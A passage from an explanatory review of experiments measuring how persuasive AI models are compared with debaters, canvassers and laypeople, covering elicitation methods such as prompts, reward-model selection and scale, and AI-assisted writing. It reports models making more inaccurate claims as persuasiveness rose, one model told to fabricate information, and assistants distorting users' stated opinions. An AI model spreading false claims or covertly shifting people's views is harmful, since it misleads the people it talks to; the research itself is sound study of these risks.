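| Canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
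| Coached debaters | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

In the first experiment, AI's lead was 8.2 points over random laypeople but only 4.6 points over uncoached debaters. The lead shrank entirely because the human persuaders were better. The comparisons with random laypeople, selected laypeople and uncoached debaters all use the same AI conversations, so adding each group's effect to AI's lead over that group gives the same AI effect, apart from rounding (12.9, 12.8 and 12.9 points). A team that had recruited only random laypeople would have reported a lead nearly twice as large as a team that had recruited only debaters.

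A model's lead over humans can therefore be a misleading measure of AI progress. Suppose one model moves opinion by 8 points and leads laypeople by 3, and a later model moves it by 11 points and leads debaters by 3. The lead is the same, although the later model is more persuasive. Comparing each model with a neutral control group would show the improvement, as long as the issues and participants were similar.

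The lead also depends on the audience and the subject. Across the ten policies, it ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points. It was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial support for the policy and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. People who already support a policy have less room to increase their support, which limits how much one persuader can outperform another.

### Coaching the debaters

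In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to help the debaters catch up with the AI that had beaten them. They built a coaching tool that let debaters chat with that AI, read its instructions, and reread their own conversations alongside the change in each persuadee's rating. The tool could also show what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. The debaters used it in two four-hour sessions and then argued the same issues again for the same kinds of reward.

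After coaching, the debaters' messages were 19% longer and contained 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation, though that was only about 1.6 extra claims. Their estimated gain in persuasiveness was only 1.0 point and may have been zero. The experiment also had no group of debaters who returned without coaching, so any gain could have come from practice alone. AI was still more persuasive than the coached debaters, except when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length.

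The researchers report that coaching narrowed AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1, although the table shows a lead of 4.6 over uncoached debaters. The 4.6 comes from a regression on the first experiment alone. To compare debaters before and after coaching, the researchers fitted one regression to both experiments, which gave 6.0 (4.6 to 7.4). This joint regression uses all the data to estimate the control group's average and the adjustments for policies, persuaders and persuadees, so conversations from the second experiment can change the estimates for the first.

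The published figures show roughly what changed. In the joint regression, AI's effect averaged 13.9 points across the two experiments. If the 1.0-point gain from coaching comes from the same regression, the figures imply these effects:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 14.4 | 13.5 |
| Debaters | 8.4 | 9.4 |
| AI's lead | 6.0 | 4.1 |

The debaters' effect in the first experiment is almost the same as before, so the larger lead comes from a higher estimate for AI, 14.4 points instead of 12.9. The table also shows that only about half of the 1.9-point narrowing came from the debaters' improvement, and the rest from a slightly lower estimate for AI in the second experiment.

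### Estimating one person's skill

A few people in a group could be as persuasive as AI even if the group's average is lower. They are hard to identify because each person holds only a few conversations, and the outcomes vary widely for reasons unrelated to the persuader. The elite debaters held about 18 conversations each. If the standard deviation of opinion change across conversations is 15 points, one debater's average has a standard error of 15/√18, or about 3.5 points, and a margin of error of about 7 points.

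With that much noise, the top performer was probably lucky. If all 56 debaters were equally skilled, each with a true effect of 8.3 points, the luckiest would still be expected to average about 16 points, well above AI's 12.9. That debater's lead over AI would probably disappear in a second set of conversations.

The usual remedy is shrinkage, the same pull towards the group average that the random intercepts in the previous regression apply:

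estimate = group average + w × (own average − group average)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

τ is the spread in true skill across the group, σ is the spread in results across one person's conversations, and n is the number of conversations each person holds. When people differ greatly in skill or hold many conversations, w is close to 1 and each person's estimate stays close to their own result. When people are nearly alike in skill and hold few conversations, w is close to 0.

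Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. This produced 318 estimates, counting the coached debaters once before coaching and once after. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for AI.

This result is less independent of the group averages than it sounds. The researchers found no variation in skill among uncoached debaters beyond what chance would produce, so they used a spread (τ) of 0.7 points, estimated from all the groups together. With 18 conversations, that makes w only about 0.04. The lucky debater who averaged 16 points would get an estimate of about 8.6, and no possible result on a 100-point scale could have raised any uncoached debater's estimate above AI's. The finding is therefore only as strong as the evidence that debaters differ so little in skill.

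That evidence isn't precise, because with so few conversations per person, a true standard deviation of 2 points between debaters could go undetected. Even with that spread, AI's effect would be 2.8 standard deviations above the debaters' average, and only about one debater in 400 would exceed it. The data therefore support the conclusion that debaters more persuasive than AI are rare, but they can't show that there are none.

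The researchers also repeated the analysis without shrinkage. Three of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI's at the 5% level. The researchers note that chance alone would produce about 16, but that assumes every persuader is exactly as persuasive as AI. If everyone were as persuasive as their group's average, chance would produce roughly one. Three is slightly more than that, so a few people may be more persuasive than the shrunken estimates suggest. Retesting the people behind those three estimates in, say, 200 new conversations each would make it much clearer whether they are.

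A tournament also relies on retesting, because someone who was lucky in one round has to do well again in the next. The selected laypeople were 2.5 points more persuasive than the random ones, but selection may not explain the whole difference. Perfectly selecting the best tenth of a group raises the average by about 1.75 standard deviations, which would be only 1.2 points if the standard deviation in skill is 0.7 points. The rest could come from the selected group's practice and better pay, from chance, or from a wider spread in skill among ordinary people.

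### Pay, practice, feedback and fatigue

Human persuaders who have little to gain may not try hard, and AI's lead would then partly reflect their lack of effort. The per-conversation bonus in the 2026 experiments reduced this problem by paying £15 multiplied by the persuader's effectiveness relative to AI. Someone half as effective as AI could expect £7.50 per conversation, so even those with no hope of a top prize had a reason to keep trying. In contrast, the random laypeople could earn only £10 extra, and nine out of ten would get no bonus.

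The canvassers had by far the highest hourly pay, yet their effect was close to that of the selected laypeople. The canvassers had no live practice on the website, while the selected laypeople had held about 13 conversations in the tournament. The canvassers also had to argue for policies that the debaters had chosen, and some of those policies probably had little to do with the canvassers' usual work. Because pay, practice and preparation varied together, the experiments can't measure the effect of any one of them, and the similar results don't show that pay or experience makes no difference. To isolate the effect of practice, researchers would have to randomly assign extra practice to some members of a single group, such as experienced canvassers.

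Feedback was less equal, because the AI in effect began with feedback that the human persuaders lacked. It received the prompt that earlier experiments on thousands of people had identified as the most effective. The debaters' five practice conversations before the first experiment did not show them how persuasive they had been, and the selected laypeople learned only whether they had advanced. The coaching tool later gave the debaters some feedback, but it came from at most a few dozen conversations each, which is a noisy guide to what works.

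The human persuaders often held several conversations in a row, but the researchers found no decline in a persuader's effectiveness from earlier conversations to later ones. There is therefore no evidence that fatigue increased AI's lead, or that shorter sessions would have reduced it.

### Objections to the comparison

All the conversations took place in writing, which removes tone of voice, facial expression and much of the rapport that canvassers build in person, and also slows people down. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, but someone speaking at 150 words a minute would say nearly 240 words in that time. AI's replies averaged 294 words, so debaters might be much closer to AI in a spoken conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wittenberg and colleagues that found political video was only minimally more persuasive than text. But a video isn't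 a conversation, so that finding doesn't account for the difference in speed. Hackenburg and colleagues' later title, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, limits the claim to writing.

The ban on pasting raises a similar concern. The debaters could have used their 21 days to write answers to common objections, but retyping them would have taken nearly as long as composing new ones. The researchers acknowledge that the ban may have slowed people down. They could have let debaters paste only from a file submitted in advance.

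Debaters may also have the wrong kind of training, because they learn to impress judges who compare two teams, not to change the mind of someone who disagrees. The researchers respond mainly with their experiment on canvassers, whose job is to persuade the people they talk to. The canvassers did no better than the debaters. In another experiment, canvassers raised money for a charity that their firm had long worked for, and AI still did better.

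The researchers also asked the human persuaders how they had argued. In 71% of conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied on facts, and AI's lead over them was 6.0 points (4.4 to 7.6). Relying too much on facts therefore doesn't seem to explain why people were less persuasive than AI. However, the persuaders chose their own approach, so this comparison doesn't show how well each approach would work if researchers assigned it at random.

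In every conversation, the persuader and persuadee were strangers, so none of the five groups could draw on the trust that friends, relatives and colleagues build up over years. Canvassers and political adverts normally address strangers too, but much everyday persuasion takes place between people who know each other. The persuadees had also signed up for online surveys. AI's lead was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, defined by characteristics such as age and politics, but people who avoid surveys could still respond differently.

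Finally, the researchers paid people to take part. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford, who notes that the conversations lasted about 14 minutes and argues that people can choose whether to open themselves to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that such long conversations would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Getting a stranger to stop and talk is a large part of a canvasser's job, and in the experiments neither the canvassers nor the AI had to do it. If one person in ten would talk to a canvasser and one in thirty to a chatbot, the canvassers' 6.9-point effect would average 0.69 points across everyone approached, and AI's 12.8-point effect would average 0.43.

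## How prompts, training, length and speed change the measured effect

When studies compare AI and human persuasion, researchers' choices affect the AI's results as much as the humans'. Researchers use prompting and training, together called elicitation, to bring out a model's full persuasive ability. The same model can score several points higher or lower under different elicitation, so a score describes a model with a particular prompt, training and set of limits on its replies.

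The best evidence on how much each choice matters comes from the *Levers* experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues between December 2024 and May 2025. Some people took part more than once, so the 76,977 participants across the three experiments were 42,357 different people. The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect of a conversation.

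| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of a plain request to persuade | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) |
| A reward model that picks the replies, open models | 2.32 |
| A reward model that picks the replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
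| Ten times the computation in a model's initial training | 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) |
| Personal information about the persuadee | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) |

The rows come from different sets of models and conversations, so adding them up would not give the effect of making every change at once.

### Eight prompts

In each conversation, the software randomly gave the model one of eight prompts. The basic one told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Six others described a strategy:

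- presenting facts and evidence
- telling stories
- showing that other people agree
- appealing to the persuadee's own moral values
- drawing out the persuadee's views before arguing, as in deep canvassing
- using techniques from debates in the British parliament

The eighth prompt described all of these strategies and let the model use any of them or none.

The information prompt had the largest effect, at 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by only 1.4 points, and moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt. A model free to choose among the strategies was therefore less persuasive than one told to use facts, so testers can't assume that a model will find its most persuasive approach on its own.

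These results show only how well each strategy worked as the models carried it out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that storytelling and deep canvassing may work less well when an AI system uses them, for example because people see it as less empathetic. The best prompt also varies between models. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues described earlier, GPT-4.1 had a larger estimated effect with a plain request than with an instruction to use information.

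### Training a model to persuade

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing, a stage called pre-training. Post-training then shapes how it behaves, for instance by teaching it to hold a conversation. The researchers tried two ways of adding persuasion to post-training.

One was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The researchers used about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, and this made no significant difference. The other used a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies. It worked as follows:

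1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations between GPT-4o and persuadees, along with how far each persuadee's opinion had moved.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict that movement from the conversation up to any given point.
3. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn.
4. The reward model scored the candidates, and the software sent the persuadee only the one with the highest score.

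The persuading model itself doesn't change in this procedure. The gain comes from discarding its weaker replies, and a standard formula shows what that gain depends on:

gain per reply = e × r × s

Here s is how widely the candidates differ in true persuasiveness, r is how well the reward model's scores correlate with it, and e is how many standard deviations the best of several random draws from a bell curve lies above the average. For 12 candidates e is 1.63, and for 20 it is 1.87, so going from 12 to 20 raises e by only about 15%. If the candidates are nearly the same, s is close to zero and the procedure achieves little, however many there are. The researchers suggest that commercial models gained only 0.63 points partly because their replies may be more consistent.

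For open models, the reward model raised the effect by 2.32 points from a baseline of 7.3. Hackenburg and colleagues report that it raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers had trained the 6-point version only for general conversation, so testing that version alone would have missed a third of the effect that someone with the right data could get from the model. Even the 9-point figure may be an underestimate, because the reward model chose only between replies to the same prompt and could not switch strategy.

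### Model size and model versions

To measure size, the researchers used the amount of computation in pre-training. For the open models in the study, this is

computation = 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. Ten times as much computation went with 1.59 more points across all the models, and with 1.83 more (1.42 to 2.25) among open models that had all received the same post-training. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2.9 points for a tenfold increase in size in the single-message study described earlier, because that study counted parameters. If a developer makes a model ten times larger and also trains it on ten times as much text, computation rises a hundredfold, and the *Levers* estimate for that is 3.2 points.

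The researchers fitted a straight line because a flexible curve did not predict significantly better. But their results for the Llama 3 family suggest the gains may shrink as models get larger. From the 8-billion-parameter model to the 70-billion one, the effect rose from 5.2 to 8.0 points, or 2.9 points per tenfold increase in computation. From 70 to 405 billion, it rose only to 8.7, or 1.0 point per tenfold increase. The margins of error on the two steps are about 1.5 and 1.3 points, so it remains uncertain from these three models whether the gains shrink.

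Among commercial models, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The estimated gain was 0.32 points per tenfold increase in computation, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than both GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which researchers believe are much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 points, although the two are thought to be the same size and to differ only in post-training. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in computation, gaining 3.5 points from size alone would take about 160 times as much computation. Both versions were called GPT-4o, so a test report that gives only the model's name does not show which one was tested, even though the difference between them was larger than the effect of the best prompt.

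### Personal information

The researchers gave models personal information in three ways. In the first experiment, they added the participant's initial rating and written explanation to the prompt. In the second, they fine-tuned models on conversations that included these details and nine further facts, such as age, education and party. In the second and third, the reward model could use this information when it picked replies. None of these methods added more than 1 point to the persuasive effect. The average gain was 0.43 points, about 5% of the 8.5-point effect without personal information.

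Smaller studies could easily miss such a gain or greatly overestimate it. A study would need about 16,600 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.43 points, if final ratings have a standard deviation of 14 points after adjustment for first ratings, as in the GPT-4.5 comparison in the section on messages and conversations.

The estimate also leaves out much of what people usually mean by personalisation, because the experiments measure only the added effect of giving the model a profile beforehand. In a conversation, people reveal their views and objections, and the model can respond to these with or without a profile.

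### Counting claims and checking them

Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that information explained why some prompts and models were more persuasive, so they counted fact-checkable claims, such as "the waiting list has doubled since 2019", but not statements like "patients deserve better". GPT-4o extracted 466,769 of these claims from the models' messages. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each one from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and the researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate.

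To check this procedure, two professional fact-checkers counted and rated the claims in 198 messages. Their average counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87, and their accuracy ratings at 0.84. These correlations are probably higher than they would be for ordinary messages, because the researchers deliberately chose messages with zero to ten claims, and a wide range raises correlations. If the true counts had varied half as much and GPT-4o had made errors of the same size, the correlation of 0.87 would have been about 0.66. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the check doesn't cover the models that made the most claims. Errors matter less when researchers average over thousands of conversations, provided GPT-4o doesn't consistently overcount for some models and undercount for others.

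Across the eight prompts, each additional claim per conversation was associated with a gain of 0.30 points (0.23 to 0.38). The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. Newer models may make still more. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 2.01 claims per message for a newer model with the same persuasion prompt and 60 of the same issues as the *Levers* experiments, where the average was 0.70. That average covers many models and prompts, so the newer model may not be the only reason for the gap.

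### Accuracy fell as persuasion rose

Overall, 81% of the claims in the *Levers* experiments were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Information prompt, GPT-4o (March 2025) | Rose | 62%, compared with 78% for other prompts |
| Information prompt, GPT-4.5 (third experiment) | Rose | 72%, compared with 82% for other prompts |
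| Newer version of GPT-4o | Rose by 3.5 points | Fell by 12.5 percentage points |
| Reward model, open models | Rose by 2.3 points | Fell by 2.2 percentage points |
| Supervised fine-tuning, open models | No significant change | Rose by 4.9 percentage points |

Although a smaller share of its claims were accurate, the information prompt gave persuadees roughly twice as many accurate claims as the other prompts did, and more than four times as many inaccurate ones. With the information prompt, 25 claims at 62% accuracy come to about 15 accurate and 10 inaccurate. With the other prompts, 10 claims at 78% would be about 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate.

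The evidence suggests that false claims are a by-product of these models making so many claims, rather than what makes the models more persuasive. In some conversations, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 percentage points higher than with the ordinary information prompt, but its estimated effect was 0.7 points lower, a difference that was not significant. Because the rise in inaccurate claims was small, this was a weak test of what wholesale fabrication would do. The researchers also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion after adjusting for the total number of claims.

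Persuadees seem to have done little to resist false claims. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked persuadees whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

### An AI held to human speed

In the 2026 experiments, AI replied almost instantly and at far greater length than the elite debaters. To test whether speed and length explained AI's lead, the researchers added a group in which AI had to write about as slowly and as much as a debater. They drew the delay before each reply at random from a bell curve centred on 92 seconds.

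Length was harder to control, because the models followed instructions about word counts only loosely, and some of them consistently wrote too much. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day, using the formula

new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's own average so far, and p is the share of the planned sample already collected. Suppose E is 51 words, the figure the researchers aimed for, and a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the sample. The new target is

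(51 − 0.4 × 60) / (1 − 0.4) = 27 / 0.6 = 45 words

If a model averages 60 words per reply over the first 40% of the sample and 45 over the rest, it finishes at 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 45 = 51. The correction has to happen early, because if the average were still 60 after 80% of the sample, the remaining replies would have to average 15 words to reach 51, and after 90% the required length would be below zero. The models finished at an average of 55 words, close to the debaters' 54. The method matches only the average, so individual replies could still be much longer or shorter than a debater's.

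| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Turns | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without limits | 294 | under 1 | 6.5 | about 37 |
| AI with limits | 55 | 92 | 6.4 | about 12 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.7 | about 4.6 |

The last figure is an estimate from the report that coaching added about 1.6 claims, a rise of 54%.

The limits reduced AI's effect by 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5), which eliminated its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters. The remaining difference was 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6), so a true gap of about a point in either direction is still possible, but a lead as large as the original is not.

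The experiment shows that the limits together made AI less persuasive, but not which limit was responsible. Shorter replies hold less information. Slower replies give persuadees a minute and a half to think of objections, or to get bored and distracted. Researchers could separate the effects of length and delay by randomly assigning four versions of the AI: long and fast, long and slow, short and fast, and short and slow. If short, fast replies did as badly as short, slow ones, the delay would not matter.

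With the limits in place, persuadees' ratings of how strong their partners' arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 11.8 points. Their ratings of feeling understood and enjoying the conversation fell by 6.8 and 6.4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues take the larger drops as a sign that the limits mainly removed information. But people who found a conversation less convincing may also remember it as less informative, so the weaker persuasion could partly explain the lower ratings.

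### Does the volume of information do the work?

The researchers attribute AI's greater persuasiveness to the larger number of claims it makes. Their most striking evidence is that, across human and AI groups together, the average number of claims accounts for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups (an R-squared of 0.89). The number of claims is measured on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 claims to 10 counts the same as going from 10 to 20.

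That figure comes from only 13 group averages. Even if the groups were independent, the 95% interval for R-squared would run from about 0.67 to 0.97. The same value of 0.89 for the human groups alone is even weaker evidence, because the two experiments had only four kinds of human persuader. With four points, a fit that good would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Averaging also hides most of the differences between people, so claims could explain nearly all the variation between groups and still barely help predict which individuals will change their minds.

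The researchers randomly assigned persuaders, not the number of claims, and the persuaders who made more claims also differed in fluency, length and choice of argument. Comparing individual conversations doesn't solve this problem, because a curious persuadee asks more questions, hears more claims in reply and may have been easier to persuade anyway. The 2025 comparison between prompts is better because the prompts were randomly assigned, but asking a model for evidence can also change its tone and the relevance of what it writes.

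In the 2025 experiments, the number of claims explains only a small part of the reward model's effect on open models. The reward model increased persuasion by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the added claims account for about 0.35 points of that increase. The reward model must have been selecting mostly for something else, perhaps arguments that better suited the person being persuaded.

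The other is the tie between the limited AI and the coached debaters. On the logarithmic scale, the 4.2-point difference between 12 and 37 claims implies that going from 4.6 to 12 claims should add about 3.6 points. The limited AI should therefore have beaten the debaters by that much, but the two tied. Either the debaters got more out of each claim, or the delay hurt the AI for reasons unrelated to claims. The researchers' own regression is consistent with this. When it left out the limited AI, humans and AI with the same number of claims were about equally persuasive (humans 0.9 points behind, interval −3.0 to 1.1). When it included the limited AI, humans were 1.4 points ahead (−0.1 to 3.0).

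Stronger evidence that facts matter comes from experiments that removed them. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had GPT-4 argue against conspiracy theories that participants believed, and varied one feature of the conversation at a time. In one group, the model could not use evidence, counterarguments or reasoning, though it still told people that the theory was false. This was the only change that substantially weakened the effect, even though others included roughly halving the length of the replies and telling the model to inform people instead of persuading them. In a second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's belief worked about as well as a conversation.

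The test with shorter replies had 137 people, in groups sized to reliably detect a halving of the effect, so it could have missed a moderate loss. Its length limit was also much milder than the one in the 2026 experiments, which cut replies by more than 80%. Both results could hold if the first few relevant facts produce most of the effect. But the condition without facts also removed reasoning, so it shows that substantive argument matters without showing whether the number of facts does.

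In the quiz study, Liu and colleagues proposed instead that Claude led because it sounded more certain. They counted "maximisers", words such as "completely" and "definitely", and found that Claude used them more often than the human persuaders. They then estimated how much of Claude's lead each of five features of its writing explained.

| Feature | Estimated share of Claude's 7.9-point lead |
|---|---|
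| Maximisers | 1.4 points (0.7 to 2.7) |
| Number of words | 4.8 points (−1.4 to 10.9) |

The other three features (hedges such as "maybe", milder intensifiers and emotional tone) contributed almost nothing. Only the result for maximisers was statistically significant, which is why the authors emphasise confidence. But the estimate for word count is more than three times as large, though less precise, so the quiz study is compatible with volume being the main cause. The analysis was exploratory, and it counted words regardless of how Claude used them. DeepSeek used maximisers even more often than Claude but was less persuasive.

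The 2026 experiments did not show the same pattern. AI used fewer maximisers than the human persuaders, and adjusting for maximisers, milder intensifiers and hedges did not reduce its lead. Confidence may still matter more in a quiz, where people have two or three minutes per question and no settled view. For political opinions, the evidence suggests that an argument's content matters more than its tone, but it does not show how much of the benefit comes from the number of claims and how much from their relevance.

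### Reporting the settings

A test of persuasiveness should report at least two results, one for ordinary use and one for the best elicitation the testers could find. In the *Levers* experiments, the two results differed widely. To estimate the higher one, the researchers trained an algorithm to predict which combinations of model, prompt, training and personal information would persuade most, then measured the effect in 500 conversations that were not used to train the algorithm. Using separate conversations avoids inflating the estimate with combinations that did well only by chance.

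| | Average setting | Most persuasive settings |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on all persuadees | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Effect on those who initially disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

The "average setting" already includes prompts designed to persuade, so it isn't what an ordinary user would encounter. *Just the Facts* suggests that ordinary users could still be persuaded, since a model that aimed only to inform had about the same effect. To measure the default effect, testers should include a model with no instruction to persuade and compare its effect with that of a neutral chat.

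The report should also give the exact model version, the prompt wording, the number of candidate replies the software chose from, and any limits on length, delay and number of turns. The setting matters too. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the field experiment on universal basic income described earlier, one open conversation in a survey moved opinion ten times as far as the hidden persuasion did.

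The right limits on length and speed depend on the use being tested. People who open a chatbot expect long, instant answers, so an AI without limits is the right one to test for that use. An account that pretends to be a person can't send 294 words in under a second without revealing that it is an AI. In the 2026 experiments, persuadees rated the AI as 7.5 points more human-like when it wrote short, slow replies, but those replies also eliminated its lead over the debaters.

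## Writing by people and AI together

Most of the experiments described so far compared people with AI, but many people write with AI's help. A campaign worker might ask a model for ten versions of an email and send the best one, or draft the email and have a model polish it. To measure what the person and the AI each contribute, researchers need text written by people alone, by AI alone and by the two together, plus a neutral text as a control. They should draw the readers of all four from the same pool.

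### Two measures of the gain

Call the persuasive effect of the human texts H, that of the AI texts A, and that of the joint texts J. Working together can then produce two kinds of gain:

gain over the human alone = J − H

gain over the better of the two = J − (the larger of H and A)

Suppose arguments for the tram line move readers by 5 points when people write them, by 9 when a model does, and by 7 when people and the model write together. The gain over the human alone is 2 points, so the writers benefited from the model. The gain over the better of the two is −2 points, because the model did better alone. A study without an AI-alone group would find only the 2-point gain. A campaign might then give its writers an AI assistant even though unedited AI text would have moved readers further.

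Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, use "human augmentation" to mean that people with AI do better than people alone, and "human–AI synergy" to mean that they do better than both people alone and AI alone. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on many kinds of task, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). In one of the experiments, Cabrera and colleagues asked people to identify fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%.

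Most of these tasks involved choosing between fixed options. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the estimated gain over the better of the person or the AI working alone was 0.19, but its interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48. Creative tasks did significantly better than decision tasks on this measure, but only 34 results covered them, and they may have produced no gain.

When H and A are close, the second measure is biased against joint work, because the larger of two noisy estimates tends to be too high, as does the score of a model's best prompt. If the true effects were equal and each estimate had a standard error of 1 point, the larger estimate would be about 0.56 points too high on average, and the gain would be too low by the same amount. Researchers can avoid this bias by splitting the data in half, as they can with prompts.

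### Who has the last word

Joint writing takes several forms, which differ in who controls the final text.

| Form | What the person does | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting and selecting | Edits the prompt or picks from several outputs | The person chooses the text, but the model words it |
| Editing a draft | Changes what the model wrote | The person |
| AI revision | Writes a draft for the model to improve | The model, unless the person checks the result |
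| Suggestions while typing | Accepts or ignores each suggestion | The person |

People often leave AI-written text unchanged even when they can edit it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults gave their opinions on political propositions as a rating, bullet points and a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph based on one of these, and the participants had to make any edits needed for it to reflect their opinion. They edited only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly lightly, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases.

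In a follow-up with 669 writers, showing some of them a notice about how AI tends to change a text had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it. These changes include making the writer's political opinion seem more extreme, which most writers in the main study had said they didn't want. A study of "human editing" may therefore be testing text written almost entirely by the model, so researchers should report how much people changed.

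### Selecting from a model's outputs

Goldstein and colleagues' 2024 propaganda experiment, mentioned in the first section, was an early test of prompting and selecting. People edited the prompts for GPT-3, a now outdated model, and selected from its outputs.

The 2022 experiments by Bai and colleagues used equally old models but included every group the full design requires. Some participants read the human messages, AI messages or neutral texts described earlier, and others read an AI message that an earlier participant had picked from a set of five. These selected messages moved support for a smoking ban by 5.0 points (3.3 to 6.8) and for an assault weapons ban by 2.4 points (1.2 to 3.5).

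| Gain from selected messages, in points | Smoking ban | Assault weapons ban | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over human messages | 1.68 (−0.26 to 3.62) | 0.01 (−1.20 to 1.23) | 0.56 (−0.94 to 2.06) |
| Over unselected AI messages | 1.45 (−0.43 to 3.34) | 0.52 (−0.70 to 1.74) | 0.94 (−0.01 to 1.88) |

Unselected AI messages had a larger estimated effect than human messages on smoking but a smaller one on guns. Selected AI messages had an estimated gain over the more effective of these two of about 1.5 points on smoking and zero on guns, and neither was significant. Their combined gain over unselected AI messages narrowly missed significance, so selection may have helped a little.

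The formula for reward models in the previous section, gain = e × r × s, gives an estimate of how well the selectors judged persuasiveness. For the best of five candidates, e is 1.16. If the messages varied as much as those in the 720-message study, s is 3.42 points, and a perfect judge would gain about 4 points. The selectors' gain of 0.94 points implies a correlation of only about 0.24 between their judgement and the messages' true persuasiveness. This estimate is rough because s comes from other models and issues, and the gain itself is uncertain.

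A campaign could probably do better by testing the candidate messages on readers. If changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 14 points, as in the GPT-4.5 comparison described earlier, testing each message on one reader would give a correlation of about 0.24, the same as the selectors' judgement. Testing each on six readers, or 30 people in all, would raise the correlation to about 0.51 and the expected gain to 2 points.

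### Paragraphs written with and without assistance

In June 2026, Röttger and colleagues measured how persuasive some paragraphs from their main study were. They recruited 7,996 new readers to read five paragraphs each, all on different subjects. Two were written by people alone, two were AI-assisted, and one was an off-topic control text on a subject such as coral reefs or lighthouses. Readers rated their agreement with a political proposition from 0 to 100 before and after each paragraph.

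The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further than paragraphs the same writers wrote alone. The experiment had no AI-alone group, so it can't show whether the writers improved on what the model would have produced without them.

The assisted paragraphs were probably close to AI text, though. In this experiment, the model wrote every assisted paragraph from the writer's bullet points, and writers in the main study seldom changed the result, so people mainly contributed a list of reasons. To measure how much those reasons mattered, researchers could add paragraphs that a model wrote knowing only the proposition and which side to take. If these persuaded readers just as much, the writers' reasons and edits would have added nothing to the persuasiveness of the assisted paragraphs.

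The human writers were also asked to express their opinion rather than to persuade anyone, and they chose between the two versions as ways of "explaining" it to someone. If they had been offered a bonus for changing minds, they might have written stronger paragraphs, and the gain from AI might have been smaller.

The average of 1.41 points combines two different results. The researchers had earlier collected readers' impressions of each paragraph and its writer, such as how clear, informative or confident they seemed. They call the difference in impressions between a writer's own paragraph and the assisted one "distortion". For the persuasion experiment, they removed pairs where the writer clearly preferred their own version, then selected the 200 pairs with the most distortion and the 200 with the least. Assistance added 2.87 points in the high-distortion pairs and made no significant difference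 in the low-distortion ones.

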